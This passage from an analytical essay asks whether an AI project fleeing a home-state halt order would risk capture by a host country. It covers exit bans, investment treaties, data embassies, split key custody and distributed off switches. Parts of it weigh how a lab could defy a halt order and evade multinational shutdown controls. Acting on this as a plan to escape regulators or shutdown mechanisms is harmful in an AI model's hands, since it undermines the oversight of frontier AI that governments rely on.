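| Unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A central government department or the person's provincial government | 6 months to 3 years after return to China |
| Breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central government department | None stated |

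The rule on technology is the one that matters for AI staff. It requires a violation but only a possible danger. Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, points out that the commerce ministry also runs export control, so the rule lets the ministry stop people as well as goods.

The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) say that a person's job or employer isn't enough to justify a ban on leaving. They advise companies to take particular care when a core team relocates or a change of ownership sends technology abroad, both of which happened at Manus. They also tell companies to ask whether a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. If it could, a researcher might break the rules by explaining something to a colleague overseas.

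The authority that decides on a ban must give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and of the ways to challenge it. It can skip the notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. An official could probably fit most frontier AI cases into that exception, and the researcher might then learn of the ban at passport control. Someone who doesn't know the reasons for a ban will also find it hard to appeal.

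China's internet regulator said the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong added that outsiders would learn how China used its "wide remit" only from actual cases. Hamamoto, who works for a company that sells export-control software, had found no reported case and no detailed implementing rules by November 6.

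Press accounts describe a broader practice that began before the order took effect. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported in May 2026 that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. Some AI engineers previously had only to report their trips. Officials reportedly chose people based on their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. Order 841 doesn't list importance to the country as a ground, so the practice presumably rests on other powers or on informal pressure.

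In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval too, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of that report, notes that this isn't a blanket ban and that nobody knows whether it covers every restricted person's family. The order's list of grounds doesn't mention relatives.

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people are affected. But if the reports are right, someone who read only the published rules would badly underestimate the limits on leading AI staff. A haven could also restrict staff in ways its published rules don't show, and a newly arrived project would have few local contacts to warn it.

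### Researchers with foreign passports

Most of a refugee project's staff would be foreigners in the haven. Order 841 doesn't provide for exit bans on foreigners, but an older Chinese law does, for example when they are suspects in a criminal case or parties to an unresolved lawsuit. In April 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post, China also gave itself the power to bar employees of foreign companies from leaving if their company helps enforce foreign sanctions against China. An employee could be stuck there because of a decision headquarters made.

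Two American business-law scholars, Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen, found 128 cases of foreigners under exit bans in China between 1995 and 2019, about five a year, which is very few for a country with hundreds of thousands of foreign residents. The true number must be higher, because people who hope to negotiate their way out often keep quiet.

In the Gulf, commercial disputes are a more likely reason for a ban. In the United Arab Emirates, a creditor with a claim of at least 10,000 dirhams, about $2,700, can ask a court to bar a debtor who seems likely to flee from leaving the country. A host could therefore hold an AI project's director without passing a new law. A local partner with a grievance and a personal claim against the director might be enough. Such bans are probably fairly common, because the threshold is low and most residents are foreigners, but no reliable public count seems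 to exist. Most must concern ordinary debts, so they aren't evidence that Gulf governments detain valuable experts.

Many foreign workers in Qatar and Saudi Arabia used to need their employer's permission to leave the country. Qatar ended the requirement for most of them between 2018 and 2020, and Saudi Arabia followed in 2021. Both governments have run such a system and would know how to restore it.

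A researcher in trouble abroad would normally call their embassy, but if the project had defied their home government, that government might want the model or the researcher's testimony in return for its help.

A haven could weaken even this protection by offering the staff citizenship, as the UAE has offered selected scientists since 2021. The haven could then apply its rules for citizens to anyone who accepted, and embassies can usually do little for dual nationals in their other country of citizenship. Researchers who expect to leave again may therefore be safer if they remain foreigners.

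### What detention gains

In October 1946 the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 German specialists east by train, many with their families, and held them there. The rocket engineers among them, led by Helmut Gröttrup, helped Soviet teams reproduce Germany's V-2 missile. The Soviets then kept the Germans away from their own rocket program, asked them for new designs but never built any, and had sent nearly all of them home by the end of 1953. The Soviets gained what the engineers already knew but didn't trust them with much beyond that.

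Captive scientists have also done original work. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, helped develop a centrifuge for enriching uranium in a Soviet laboratory, and much of the world's enrichment still uses designs descended from it. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev designed one of the Soviet Union's best wartime bombers while imprisoned. These cases show that coercion can produce creative work, but they are famous successes, and there is no record of the ideas that prisoners kept to themselves.

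It helped that the Soviets could check the results. A centrifuge separates uranium or it doesn't, and Soviet experts could follow the work. (Zippe went home in 1956 and then rebuilt the machine in the United States, so even a successful detention didn't keep the secret for long.)

A host can check AI research in part. It can run a new model on standard tests and compare it with models elsewhere. But a disappointing score doesn't prove that the researchers held back, since training runs often disappoint anyway and a project in exile might also have older chips. If a researcher decides not to mention a promising idea, an inspector will find no evidence of it.

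Detention works better for getting researchers to hand over what they already know. If officials have seized the chips and weights but can't get the system running, they can ask the staff how to fix it and see the same day whether the answer was right. A few months of this might be enough to train local engineers. The knowledge becomes outdated as methods improve elsewhere, so it is most valuable just after a seizure.

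A host that wants new research has to set the extra control against the lost effort. In the earlier bargaining example, a willing project produced 100, could salvage 10 by leaving, and gave the host 45. Suppose an exit ban cuts what the project could salvage to zero, but resentment lowers its output to *V*. The staff can still refuse to work, so the two sides split *V* evenly:

host's share = ½ × *V*

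The host gains only if *V* is above 90, that is, if output falls by less than 10 percent. Banning a team from leaving when it was content to stay would probably be a mistake.

If the team is about to leave anyway, the host compares its half of *V* with getting nothing. Even if output fell to 40, the host would get 20. The danger is therefore greatest when the project is preparing to leave, as the Nexperia case also suggested. This gives the project a reason to get its key people out before it announces anything, although several of them taking family holidays at once might reveal the plan.

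These figures assume that the host can't run the project alone. If it could, it might stop the staff from leaving mainly to keep their knowledge from rivals.

### Families, pay and visas

Governments can also keep people from leaving for good by restricting their relatives' travel. A researcher whose children need permission to leave can attend a conference abroad but will almost certainly come back. The host keeps an employee who is in touch with the field and may work more or less normally. Zawahir and colleagues call travel bans on relatives a form of collective punishment. The pressure could be severe for a project in exile, because many of the staff would have brought their families.

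A host can also use visas to control researchers, by refusing to renew a work permit or tying it to one employer. Expulsion is a serious threat to a researcher who would face prosecution at home, though not to somebody who wants to leave. A haven could use that threat to get cooperation from people who have nowhere else to go, without detaining them.

A rich host could pay the researchers to stay. If a project had 50 researchers it couldn't do without, offering each of them $20 million a year would cost the host $1 billion a year, while 500,000 chips at a hypothetical $30,000 each would cost $15 billion. Paying researchers also avoids most of the resentment that forcing them to stay would cause, since they can tell themselves they chose to. It works less well on those who object to what the host wants the model for, and some of the researchers may have left home on principle.

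Coercion also makes it harder to recruit more researchers. Bloomberg noted that China's travel limits could hurt its AI firms' recruiting and push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict. China can absorb some of the loss because it trains so many engineers. A small haven has to recruit nearly all of its experts from abroad, and there are so few leading AI researchers that most would soon hear about a colleague who couldn't go home.

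Stopping researchers from leaving might deter later projects, but that risk restrains a host only while it wants more of them. If the host has one project, expects no others, and thinks the model it has captured will soon do most of the research, it loses little by closing the border.

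## What could make a host's promise credible?

A host that wants an AI project will promise to leave it alone, and the project needs a reason to still believe that promise a few years later. Some protections make it more expensive for the host to break its word, for example by giving the project a claim for damages. Others reduce what the host would gain from breaking it, for example by keeping the keys to the weights abroad.

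We can use the earlier bargaining example to test them. Suppose the haven promises the project 60 of the 100 they produce together and keeps 40. If the haven could get 60 by seizing the project and running it alone, seizure would bring it an extra 20. An expected penalty of more than 20 should therefore deter it. The project would lose 60, so the expected penalty needs to be only a little over a third of the project's loss.

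Pressure is harder to deter. If the host threatens seizure until the project accepts 25 instead of 60, the host gains the 35 that the project loses. Only full and certain compensation would remove that gain.

### What investment treaties cover

An *investment treaty* is an agreement between states to protect each other's investors. More than 2,600 are in force, and most let a foreign investor take a claim against the host government to international arbitrators instead of the host's own courts. *Economics of International Investment Agreements* (Horn and Tangerås, 2021) argues that this outside enforcement helps solve the hold-up problem for countries that can't make credible promises on their own.

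*AI Data Center Buildout*, a 2026 note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, applies these treaties to AI. The note is labelled as attorney advertising, and the firm earns money from such disputes, so it has a reason to make treaties sound useful. Still, the firm is fairly frank about their limits.

Many investment treaties define an investment broadly enough to include shares, loans, land, permits, grid connections and intellectual property, so a data center and a model's weights could both qualify. These treaties typically require the host to pay for anything it expropriates, directly or indirectly, to treat investors fairly and no worse than local firms, and to let them take their money out. When Peru revoked a decree that a Canadian company's silver project depended on, after local protests, arbitrators found that it had indirectly expropriated the investment. An AI project could make a similar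 argument if its host withdrew a permit the project needed to operate.

A written promise to a particular investor offers better protection than a law that offers good terms to investors in general. Spain attracted foreign investment in renewable energy by guaranteeing prices, cut those prices after the 2008 financial crisis, and has faced more than fifty claims. According to Quinn Emanuel, arbitrators were more willing to side with Spain when investors had relied only on the general scheme, while investors with more specific assurances recovered money. An AI project should therefore get a document that names it, signed by an official with the authority to make the promise.

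Many modern treaties also have exceptions for national security. Some are *self-judging*, which means the host decides for itself what its security requires, though arbitrators may still ask whether it acted in good faith. Huawei is testing the limits of security arguments in a claim it brought against Sweden in 2022, after Sweden excluded its equipment from the country's 5G network. A host that seized a frontier model could easily claim a security reason, and if the model's home state had ordered a halt because the model was dangerous, the host could cite that order in support.

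Horn and Tangerås find that it can be efficient to excuse a host from paying when an investment turns out to be harmful enough. In their model, payment depends on the actual harm. If a host seized an AI system, it would hold much of the evidence of how harmful the system was.

### Why the remedy is money

Arbitrators usually order a government to pay compensation rather than reverse what it did. In 2011 Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power, which forced the Swedish company Vattenfall to close two plants early. Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion and settled in 2021 for €1.425 billion, but the plants stayed closed. A host that badly wants an AI model could likewise pay compensation and keep the model. Even if it gave back weights it had copied, the owner couldn't be sure it had kept no other copy.

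Horn and Tangerås note that compensation must equal the investor's loss. The host's gain doesn't affect the amount. The halt order might reduce the award, because a model is worth less if its makers can't sell it in their largest market. If the host copied the weights and let the company keep trading, the company might struggle to prove any loss.

States usually pay arbitration awards against them. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, studied its awards through 2021 and found that about 90 percent of damages awards with known outcomes ended in voluntary payment or a settlement. This figure probably overstates compliance somewhat, since a settlement can be for less than the award. Some rich countries also refuse to pay. Spain's unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen in a single year and came to at least $1.3 billion.

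When a government refuses to pay, the investor has to find property that the state owns abroad and uses commercially, because courts generally won't let creditors take embassies or other official assets. A Gulf state with large foreign investments has more for creditors to find than a poor country does.

In the example above, a host with a 90 percent chance of having to pay the full 60 would expect to lose 54 to gain 20. A treaty could therefore deter an ordinary seizure quite well if the project qualified for its protection and the security exception didn't apply.

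### Could a project that defied its home state use a treaty?

The investor can bring the claim without the home government's permission. Treaties that protect only lawful investments normally require them to be lawful under the host's law, so breaking a halt order at home shouldn't by itself disqualify the project.

A suitable treaty may not exist. The United States has agreements that protect investors in Bahrain and Singapore but none with Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. A company can get around this by owning the project through a subsidiary in a country with a better treaty. But many treaties let the host deny protection to a subsidiary that does no real business in the country where it is registered, and arbitrators may reject a claim if the company reorganized when it could see the dispute coming. A project leaving in a hurry might not have time to set up a real business in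 a third country first.

This workaround also fails within the European Union. In *Achmea* (2018), the EU's top court ruled that EU law doesn't allow an investor from one member state to use such a treaty to take another member state to arbitration. A Dutch holding company would therefore give little protection to a project that moved to Austria.

A project can also lose its foreign status after it arrives. If it incorporates in the host state, it becomes a local company, and some treaties protect such companies only under special conditions. ICSID doesn't hear claims from individuals who hold the host's nationality, so a researcher who owns shares and accepts the host's passport could lose the right to bring a claim there.

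The home state might also interfere with the claim. It could forbid its banks and law firms to work for the project, or freeze any money the host paid. If the claim relies on a treaty between the home state and the host, the two governments could agree to end the treaty. Such treaties often protect existing investors for years after termination, but the governments can try to cancel that protection too.

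*Diplomatic protection*, in which a state takes up its national's case against another state, would be even less reliable, because a government can refuse for any reason. In the *Barcelona Traction* case, Spanish courts had declared a Canadian company bankrupt, and Canada eventually stopped pursuing the matter. Most of the shareholders were Belgian, so Belgium sued Spain. In 1970 the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium had no right to sue, because the company was Canadian. A project still incorporated in the country it had defied could have the same problem, since that country could refuse to help and the shareholders' governments might have no right to sue.

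### ConocoPhillips in Venezuela

Venezuela seized ConocoPhillips's stakes in three oil projects in 2007, and the company has since spent almost two decades trying to get paid, even though it had a strong claim, plenty of money and no quarrel with its home government. The United States had no investment treaty with Venezuela, but ConocoPhillips had put the projects under Dutch subsidiaries shortly before the seizure, so it could use the Netherlands' treaty.

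According to ConocoPhillips' *Note 9—Contingencies and Commitments*, the arbitrators awarded the company $8.7 billion in March 2019, later reduced to $8.5 billion, plus interest. Hugo Chávez, the president who had ordered the seizure, had died six years before the award. Venezuela then applied to have the award annulled, but a committee dismissed the application in January 2025.

A separate claim against PDVSA, the state oil company, went faster. ConocoPhillips won about $2 billion in 2018 and sought to seize PDVSA's property on Dutch islands in the Caribbean. That August PDVSA agreed to pay in full, with about $500 million due within 90 days and the rest over four and a half years, according to a company announcement carried by Shale Experts. PDVSA defaulted in 2019 after paying roughly $750 million. The payments equaled about 7 percent of the two awards before interest, and most of the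 money came after ConocoPhillips had threatened property that PDVSA needed. Recovering the rest was still the chief executive's priority in Venezuela in February 2026, according to *ConocoPhillips seeks Venezuela compensation before resuming drilling* (Wethe 2026).

The creditors' main hope of being paid is now Citgo, a US refining company owned by PDVSA. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Amber Energy plans to hold on to Citgo refineries after takeover* (2025) reported that a Delaware court had approved a $5.9 billion bid for Citgo's parent company, with the proceeds going to Venezuela's creditors. Blum's *Paul Singer’s Elliott positioned to win Venezuela’s forced sale of Citgo Petroleum* (2026) puts their claims at about $20 billion, more than half of it owed to ConocoPhillips. The bid would leave more than two thirds of the claims unpaid.

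The sale also depends on US foreign policy, because the Treasury has to approve it. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the appeals court asked the Trump administration whether this would affect the case (Argus Media). In June the court postponed its hearing by two months (Simson 2026, *Venezuela Wins Bid To Delay Hearing In Citgo Sale Case*). A project that had defied Washington would have little chance of getting similar approval.

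Venezuela is one of the worst payers, so most investors can expect better. Delay also costs the host money, because unpaid awards earn interest. But the officials who seize a project may be out of office long before anyone has to pay. Twelve years passed between the seizure and the main award, and an AI project might have nothing left to rescue after two years.

### Data embassies

A *data embassy* is a data center, or part of one, that stores a foreign state's data under that state's own law. In 2017, Estonia agreed to set up the first one in Luxembourg. It holds copies of essential records, such as the population and land registers, so that the Estonian government can keep working if an attack disables its systems at home. Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's consent, and they can't search or seize what is inside.

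An AI project would want the kind of immunity Luxembourg gave Estonia, but Luxembourg granted that immunity to another state by treaty. Luxembourg also has little reason to break its word, since Estonia is an ally and its land register is not much use to Luxembourg. The arrangement hasn't been tested with anything as tempting to seize as a frontier model.

Saudi Arabia has proposed something broader. Its finance minister presented the idea at Davos in early 2025, according to Tayara, in *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model*, and the government published a draft Global AI Hub Law that April. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* says the country has not yet enacted it. The draft describes three kinds of hub:

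| Hub | Who could use it | What a refugee project would need |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data | To become part of a foreign government's operations |
| Extended | Private operators, under a foreign state's law | A foreign government to vouch for it |
| Virtual | Customers of an approved service provider | A legal home in a state that permits its work |

A private hub has extensive privileges but requires an agreement between two states, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*. An extended hub needs one too. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the foreign government would also have to guarantee that the operators obeyed the relevant laws. A government that had just ordered a project to stop wouldn't give that guarantee.

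The virtual hub looks more promising in one respect, because the customer can be a private company. Al Tamimi (2025), another law firm, reports that the customer's data would be subject to the law of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, and that this state's authorities would handle investigations and enforcement. An American company using a hub in Saudi Arabia would therefore be subject to US law there, including any halt order.

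A project could avoid this by incorporating in a third state that permits its work. Saudi Arabia could still revoke the arrangement to protect its national interests or because of a diplomatic dispute, with a transition period of perhaps 120 days. The project could copy its model elsewhere in that time, but it would need far longer to move a data center. The virtual hub's legal protection also covers only customers' data, so the chips and staff would remain under ordinary Saudi law.

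### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes ways to stop a government from expropriating a company that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He mainly had in mind a company based in the United States with the government's approval. A refugee project's host would have the same temptation to expropriate it, and the project would have fewer allies, so some of the proposals suit it better than others.

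In Bostrom's model, people and governments worldwide buy shares in the company, perhaps with a cap of 20 percent for any one country. Powerful people in the host country would then lose money if their government seized the company. Multinationals already do something similar when they bring in prominent local families as co-investors. This should work best where the investors are influential but don't run the government. In a monarchy where the ruling family controls both the state and the largest funds, the shareholders may be the same people who would order the seizure. Foreign shareholders might also decline to invest if the home state put the project under sanctions.

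Bostrom also wants leaders to pledge, when the company is founded and regularly afterwards, that they won't nationalize it or impose confiscatory taxes. Ideally they would put the pledges into laws and treaties. A speech alone won't restrain a later government, but a specific written pledge could strengthen a claim in arbitration, as the Spanish cases show.

The company could also place data centers and copies of its weights in several countries. A government that knew it couldn't capture everything might be less inclined to try. This protects a company well against losing everything, but it gives more governments a chance to copy the model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each host has a 10 percent chance of seizing its site and that the hosts decide independently:

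| Countries with a full copy | Chance that at least one host takes the weights | Chance that the project loses every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

The last column is too optimistic, because pressure from the home state could turn several hosts against the project at once. Spreading chips across hosts is safer than spreading weights, since a host that seizes one data center gets only the chips in that building.

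Bostrom sees the other governments' ability to seize company assets as partly an advantage. If the United States broke its promises to foreign investors, countries with company assets on their territory could take those assets as a last resort. That threat might restrain the main host. It helps the company only if it deters the host, because if the countries carry it out, the company loses its property to several governments instead of one.

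Bostrom's most unusual proposal is a shared off switch. Each of *M* countries gets a cryptographic key and uses it to send regular signed messages to the data centers, which keep running only while they receive at least *N* of these messages. The number of countries that must withhold their messages to stop the machines is

*M* − *N* + 1

With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to refuse in order to stop the project. No single government could stop it, but six together could punish a host that seized it.

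This could backfire for a refugee project, because if six of the nine countries joined the home state's halt, they could switch the project off without sending anyone to the haven. The project would need partners willing to act against the host and to resist the home state, and there may not be many. The host would also hold the machines, so its engineers could try to remove the check. This would be much harder if the check were built into the chips than if it were ordinary software.

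### Keeping keys and staff elsewhere

A project can divide control without involving governments. It could encrypt the stored weights, split the key into five parts so that any three unlock them, and keep three parts with people outside the haven. Police who raided the data center could get at most two parts, too few to unlock the weights. To protect the model while it is running, the project would also need confidential computing, the sealed hardware described earlier, or enough warning to shut down.

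This would slow the project down. Someone abroad would have to approve each restart, perhaps in the middle of the night, and engineers in the haven couldn't freely inspect the weights when something went wrong. If all three people abroad were unreachable at once, the project couldn't access its stored weights.

Training in several countries requires the sites to exchange data, which can slow training. A 2-terabyte model takes 160 seconds to send over a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second. If the sites exchanged the whole model after every ten-second training step, training would take 17 times as long. Exchanging it only once every 500 steps would add about 3 percent, though the resulting model might be slightly worse. But every site would still hold the full model, so the project could keep training if it lost one site, but any host could still take the weights. Giving each site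 only part of the model would prevent any single host from getting all the weights, but the sites would then have to exchange data during every step.

Even so, divided keys could be worth a moderate delay. In the bargaining example, a host that could get 60 by running the project alone pushed the project's share down to 25. Suppose divided keys cut the host's 60 to 20 but the slower work reduces total output from 100 to 90. The project, which could still salvage 10 by leaving, would get

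10 + ½ × (90 − 10 − 20) = 40

The project gains 15 even though there is less to share, because the host's threat to go it alone is weaker.

The people who hold the keys become targets. The country where they live could arrest them or hand them over to the home state. The haven could also stop their colleagues from leaving until the key holders cooperated, and a person may give up a key to get a colleague home. A rule against releasing a key while any colleague is under an exit ban would help only if the key holders were willing to follow it. Spreading the key holders across several countries makes it harder for one government to pressure them all, but it also slows ordinary work.

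Key staff can also live outside the host country, so that a host that seized the weights and chips would lack the people who could build the next model. But staff inside the country would still know a lot, and a team that works across borders has to put more of its knowledge in writing, where police can find it.

### Reputation

A host that expects to need more foreign investment has a reason to keep its word, as in the self-enforcing deals described earlier. Venezuela shows how long the damage from a seizure can last. It opened its oil industry further to foreign companies in January 2026, and the American company Continental Resources signed a preliminary agreement with PDVSA. But by September, ExxonMobil, which lost its projects there in 2007, still hadn't committed to returning (Lopez 2026, *Venezuela Reopened Its Oil Fields, and Exxon Has Still Not Said Yes*). Sanctions also explain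 some of the hesitation.

The prospect of this damage didn't stop Venezuela in 2007, and it might protect a refugee AI project even less. If the host seized a company that its home government had outlawed, other investors may not feel threatened. An oil company in good standing could reasonably expect different treatment. The seizure might even improve the host's reputation with the home state.

Seizing a model would do more damage to a host that was trying to become a center for AI. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want many foreign companies to put data centers on their territory, and those companies would notice if either government seized a model from one of them.

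### Outside patrons

A powerful state could also protect the project by threatening the host. The United States can do this to countries that need its chips. *If Compute is the New Oil*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that in late 2025 the US government allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy advanced Nvidia chips only if they met strict security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier dropped its Chinese technology under US pressure. If Washington wanted to protect a project, such as a Chinese lab that had moved to the Gulf with American approval, the threat of withholding chips might restrain the host better than a treaty would.

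The same power would work against a project that had fled the United States. China could act as patron instead. CSIS describes China as a real alternative for Gulf states because it controls chip exports less tightly, though its chips are less advanced. The United States also relies on the Gulf for energy, money and data center sites, so a Gulf host has some room to resist American pressure.

A patron has interests of its own, as Venezuela has found since Maduro's capture. The United States took control of the country's oil sales and put the proceeds in an account it manages. Lee and Goodman (2026) report in *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela* that by the end of September it had returned almost 99 percent of the $12.26 billion collected. But Venezuelan officials have to ask for approval before they get the money. Mishra (2026) reports in *US secures access for majority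 control of 65bbbl of Venezuelan oil* that the United States has also agreed with the interim authorities on majority control of about 65 billion barrels of oil reserves.

Venezuela had little choice, since US forces had just removed its president, whereas an AI project could at least look for the patron with the best terms. But a patron could similarly let the project keep nearly all its income while deciding who may use the model. A patron that wanted the model for itself might also try to capture the project, as the host might.

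### When the prize is larger than any penalty

Penalties deter a host only if they exceed what it gains by breaking its promise, and some governments might expect a frontier model to give them a decisive and lasting advantage over their rivals. Suppose sole control of the model is worth 300 to the host instead of 60. If the host seizes the model and pays the project's entire loss of 60, it still has 240, compared with the 40 it gets by keeping its promise. Arbitrators couldn't change that, because they can't award more than the loss.

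The threat of lost business also fails to hold the host to its promise. In the earlier example of a self-enforcing deal, 10 a year was worth 100 to a patient host, so the project would have to pay more than 30 a year to outweigh a prize of 300. If the advantage was decisive, the host might also no longer need foreign investors or worry about creditors.

Bostrom worries that AGI companies may be more vulnerable to expropriation than defense contractors, because they could make enormous profits or become central to national security. He adds that they create few jobs for their size and the public may blame them for unemployment, so they could have few defenders.

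A host might keep its promise because a seized model would soon fall behind without new chips and researchers, which the project could withhold if it kept some of each abroad. This argument fails if a worldwide halt has stopped the host's rivals, or if the model can do most of the research on its successor.

The project could also give the host much of the advantage voluntarily. If a contract for priority use was already worth 250 to the host, seizure would add only 50, and an award of 60 would again be enough to deter it. Oil companies do something similar when they pay higher taxes to avoid nationalization. But researchers who left home to escape government control may not want to work for a foreign army, and the host could keep asking for more.

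Rival states might not let a small haven keep a decisive advantage. The United States or China could cut off its supplies, sabotage the data center or attack it. A haven that expected this would have less to gain from taking over the model. But its rivals might feel just as threatened by an independent project on its territory. The danger would then give the haven a reason to refuse the project or hand it over, and would do little to make it respect the project's ownership.

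Officials also can't be sure that a model will be decisive. A government that guesses wrong could lose its chip supply and reputation for a model that is out of date in a year. This uncertainty probably protects a project best in its early years, when the model is useful but not obviously worth a confrontation. It protects the project less as the model improves, because the host can see what it does and revise its estimate.

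Protections that limit what a host can seize hold up better when the project is very valuable, because they don't depend on the host fearing a later penalty. If the police can't decrypt the weights, it matters less how much the government wants them. But a government that expected a decisive advantage would spend heavily to break the encryption or find the people with the keys, and it could start with the staff still in the country.

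## Would the risk of capture keep a project from fleeing?

A project that is thinking of fleeing a halt order has to compare staying at home with two possible results abroad: a haven that leaves it alone and a haven that captures it. Let *q* be the chance of capture. If the project's leaders care only about the average result, they should flee when

(1 − *q*) × value of a safe haven + *q* × value if captured > value of staying

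In the earlier bargaining example, a safe haven is worth 60 to the project, which produces 100 there after spending 40 on the move. Capture is worth −15, because a host that can run the project alone leaves it with only 25, minus the 40 spent on moving. Staying home is worth 20. The left side of the rule is then 60 − 75*q*, which is more than 20 as long as *q* is below 40/75, or about 53 percent. With these numbers, a project that expected a 50 percent chance of capture would still go.

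A stricter halt order raises that threshold. The 20 for staying might represent income from older models that the home state still lets the company sell. If the order stops those sales too and staying is worth nothing, the threshold becomes 60/75, or 80 percent. The project now has less to lose by leaving, so it takes a higher risk of capture to keep it at home. If staying were worth −15, perhaps because the home state was about to take over the company itself, the risk would not deter the project at all, because even certain capture abroad would be no worse than staying.

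The 60 is generous, since it assumes that a safe haven takes nothing in return for its hospitality. The −15 may be generous too, because a captor could take everything and leave the project with −40, the cost of the move. Less favourable assumptions bring the thresholds down:

| Safe haven takes | Captor leaves the project | Threshold if staying is worth 20 | Threshold if staying is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
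| Nothing | 25 | 53% | 80% |
| 20 | 25 | 36% | 73% |
| Nothing | Nothing | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | Nothing | 25% | 50% |

The thresholds vary a lot, but the stricter halt raises every one of them by at least 20 percentage points.

The *q* in the rule is the leaders' own estimate, which may be wrong. People who have just decided that their own government is wrong about their model may also be rather confident in their judgment of a foreign government. Leaders who dislike risking the whole company would stay home at a lower *q* than the table suggests.

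### Whom the risk fails to deter

Some teams would be happy to work for the host government, because they share its politics or want a rich state to pay for their chips. This isn't strictly capture, because the host isn't acting against the team's will, but the home state would still see the model end up under foreign control. In the decision rule, such a team might value state control at 30 instead of −15. Staying is worth only 20 to them, so they would go even if they were certain the host would take over.

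Other teams expect to finish before the host acts. Suppose the chance of capture is 20 percent in each year the project spends in the haven. The chance of capture is then 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, over three years and 59 percent over four. With a threshold of 53 percent, a team that needs three years goes and a team that needs four stays home. If the stricter halt has raised the threshold to 80 percent, even a team that needs seven years goes. This calculation treats a late capture as just as bad as an early one, which makes fleeing look worse than it is. But it also assumes a constant risk, when a host has more reason to act as the model gets better, so a team that counts on finishing first may be underestimating the risk in its last year.

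Researchers who leave on their own, without chips or weights, have much less to fear, because their move costs little and the host gets only what they know. They still run some risk of an exit ban like the one that kept the founders of Manus in China. The French lab Mistral, founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, shows that people can do this without any order from Washington to stop.

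It is less clear how much the home state loses when the experts leave. If Redwood Research is right that memorized expertise isn't enough to compete, it loses little. But Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely given up by 2000, because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. In their view, experts who move to the countries with the best pay and computers can likewise make controls on AI largely ineffective over time. Encryption software ran on ordinary computers, though, so cryptographers who emigrated could be useful without the million chips an AI project might need.

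### Stopping the project at home

Companies seldom flee from regulation even when capture isn't a concern. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* explains that a firm facing a burdensome rule can comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity to a laxer country while still hoping to serve its old customers. Google took the third course when it scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and then showed extracts to readers in Europe. A lab could similarly train in a haven and sell everywhere else. The haven has a reason to help because it shares in the gains, as Ireland did when it attracted technology companies with low taxes and light rules.

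Lancieri and colleagues nevertheless consider evasion relatively rare, partly because firms expect the home state to extend its rules abroad. After a US court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand over emails it stored in Europe, Congress passed a law in 2018 that covers American companies' data anywhere in the world. Evasion is also much harder for a company with large physical assets that police can seize. An AI project's weights would fit on a few disks, but its data centers are about as hard to move as a steelworks, so it could evade a rule on selling a model more easily than a rule on training one.

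Anders Woodruff argues in a 2026 essay for Redwood Research that the US government could block a frontier company's departure without any new law, by using the export rules and emergency powers mentioned earlier. The emergency-powers law requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, a phrase that presidents have read broadly. The law covers weights as well as money and equipment. It would apply even to a company that left its chips behind, because moving would still require doing business with foreigners. Breaking either set of rules is a crime, so the company's leaders would risk prison.

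A company that managed to leave the United States would still have trouble operating. The US government could threaten to cut chip manufacturers off from American equipment and software if they supplied the company. Every major international bank wants to do business in the United States, so the company might struggle even to pay salaries. If it had smuggled out its weights, investigators would probably notice that a highly capable model had appeared without any visible training run.

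Woodruff also expects the government to use these powers. A frontier lab's departure would be a national shock, comparable to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. Moving to an ally might not help, since Washington has used sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran. Woodruff concludes that labs can't credibly threaten to leave when they bargain with their government. The one exception is a company so far ahead of its rivals that it could abandon its American assets and still lead.

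One objection from readers of the essay was that the U.S. government lets Nvidia sell chips to China and lets American companies build data centers in the Gulf. Woodruff accepts this as weak evidence of a more permissive attitude. But he replies that chip sales bring profits and jobs to the United States, while a departing lab takes them away. The government can also stop chip sales later, but it can hardly force a company to come back.

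Another reader doubted that export controls covered weights at all. A rule from January 2025 had covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before its main obligations took effect. The June 2026 order against Anthropic weakens this objection, because the government demanded a licence for any export of two particular models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the most novel parts of that order were treating a model itself as a controlled item and remote use as an export. Carrying the weights abroad on a disk looks much more like an ordinary export, so the government would have a better case against a lab that fled than it had in June.

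A third objection was that in a few years existing hardware won't matter, only where companies install new chips. That seems right, but it helps a patient company more than one that has just received a halt order. The patient company would still need chipmakers willing to defy Washington.

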